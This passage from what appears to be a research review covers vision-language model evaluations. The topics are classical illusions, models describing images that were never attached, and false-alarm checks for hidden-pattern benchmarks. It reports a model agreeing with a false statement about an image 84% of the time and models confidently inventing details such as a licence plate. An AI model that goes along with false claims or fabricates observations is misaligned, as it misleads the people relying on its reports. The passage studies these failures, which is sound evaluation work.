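*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) separates those two questions using 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the parts that cause the effect. For many illusions, reversing the drawing moves the effect to the other side, making the top line, for example, seem longer instead of the bottom one.

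Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking on and off, answered questions about every image at eight levels of instruction, ranging from a false statement about the picture to the correct answer. This produced 460,800 responses in total.

When asked which line is actually longer, the models gave the illusion answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases. When the prompt stated the truth and then asked which line looks longer, they gave it in 71% to 89%. Asking which line looks longer encourages models to name a side instead of answering "same", so Watanabe also analyzed just the answers that named a side. A model that always said "top" would name the illusion's side half the time across the normal and reversed drawings. Sonnet with thinking named it 85% of the time, which shows that its answers depended on the drawing, not just on the name of the illusion. Haiku without thinking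 was close to chance at 55%.

The controls gave a different result for some figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with notches facing inward make people see a triangle that has no drawn outline. When the notches face outward, people don't see a triangle, but the models reported one in 90% to 100% of cases. The models also reported the usual effects in controls for the Fraser spiral and for two patterns that seem to move. These false alarms occurred because the models recognised a famous figure.

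Watanabe found evidence that Sonnet with thinking on based its answers on the drawing itself for 16 of the 25 illusions, and that Haiku with thinking off did so for 6. The answers therefore depend on both seeing and remembering, in proportions that vary by figure and model. Even where the drawing mattered, the models may have learned how people describe such pictures instead of processing them as people do. The study tested no people and only one company's models.

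Watanabe told the models, falsely, that one side of a control image was slightly larger. When Sonnet named a side, it agreed with the false statement 84% of the time. On images with an illusion, its answers mostly followed the illusion and contradicted the statement. A suggestion in the prompt may therefore have the most influence when the picture offers no evidence either way, as when it has nothing hidden in it.

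### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images that they never attached. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. On average, the models described non-existent details without any sign of doubt in more than 60% of their answers. When the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

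GPT-5 marked the responses, counting as a "mirage" any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The rate may therefore include a few refusals or irrelevant replies. The rate also applies mainly to models accessed through an API. Asadi and colleagues found that ordinary chat products noticed the missing image more often.

Four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks without the images. Luck explains only part of this, though most of the questions are multiple choice. GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions in a microscopy test correctly without images and 61.5% with them, while guessing among five options would give 20%. Its accuracy fell when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A test that tells models to guess may therefore underestimate how much they can infer from the questions alone.

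Designers of hidden-pattern tests could run the same check by sending their usual prompt with no image and no explanation. The check would matter most for tests with a list of answers, or with real words that a model can guess from a few letters or the wording of the question. It wouldn't replace images with nothing hidden, because a model that invents a picture when none is sent may still correctly describe an image of an ordinary street. On HC-Bench, models denied that a word was present even when the prompt named it, so a model that invents pictures won't necessarily report hidden content that isn't there.

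### Reading hidden-pattern scores

Guessing does not inflate near-zero scores on open questions. A model that guessed a random word from a list of 1,000 for each of the 56 hidden texts in HC-Bench would have about a 5% chance of getting any right. Answering "yes" more readily would not help it name the word. The scores could be too low, however, if a model detects a faint pattern but does not report it. Before further training, Qwen3-VL-4B drew no box on about a quarter of the photographs with animals. GPT-6 Astra often declined to read the text in the moderation images.

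If a model detects more hidden content after images are filtered, it also needs to be checked for false alarms on filtered images with nothing hidden, especially when the question is yes or no. GPT-4o's score on hateful images rose from 3% to 70% after blurring and equalisation, but that result came without a false-alarm check. The same treatment also turns ordinary scenes into dark blobs. Gains in transcription are more convincing, but a developer still needs to know how often the model reports words in filtered images that contain none.

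The check should use the same filter and prompt on matched scenes with nothing hidden and on ordinary photographs. The "No illusion" images in *Illusory VQA* meet part of this need, but the images with harmless digits in the tests of Adaptive View Retrieval do not, because each still hides something.

A test also needs many empty images to show that false alarms are rare. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 100 empty images, so a perfect result on 100 can't rule out that rate, which would produce 30,000 wrong reports per million uploads. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 empty images and no false alarms.
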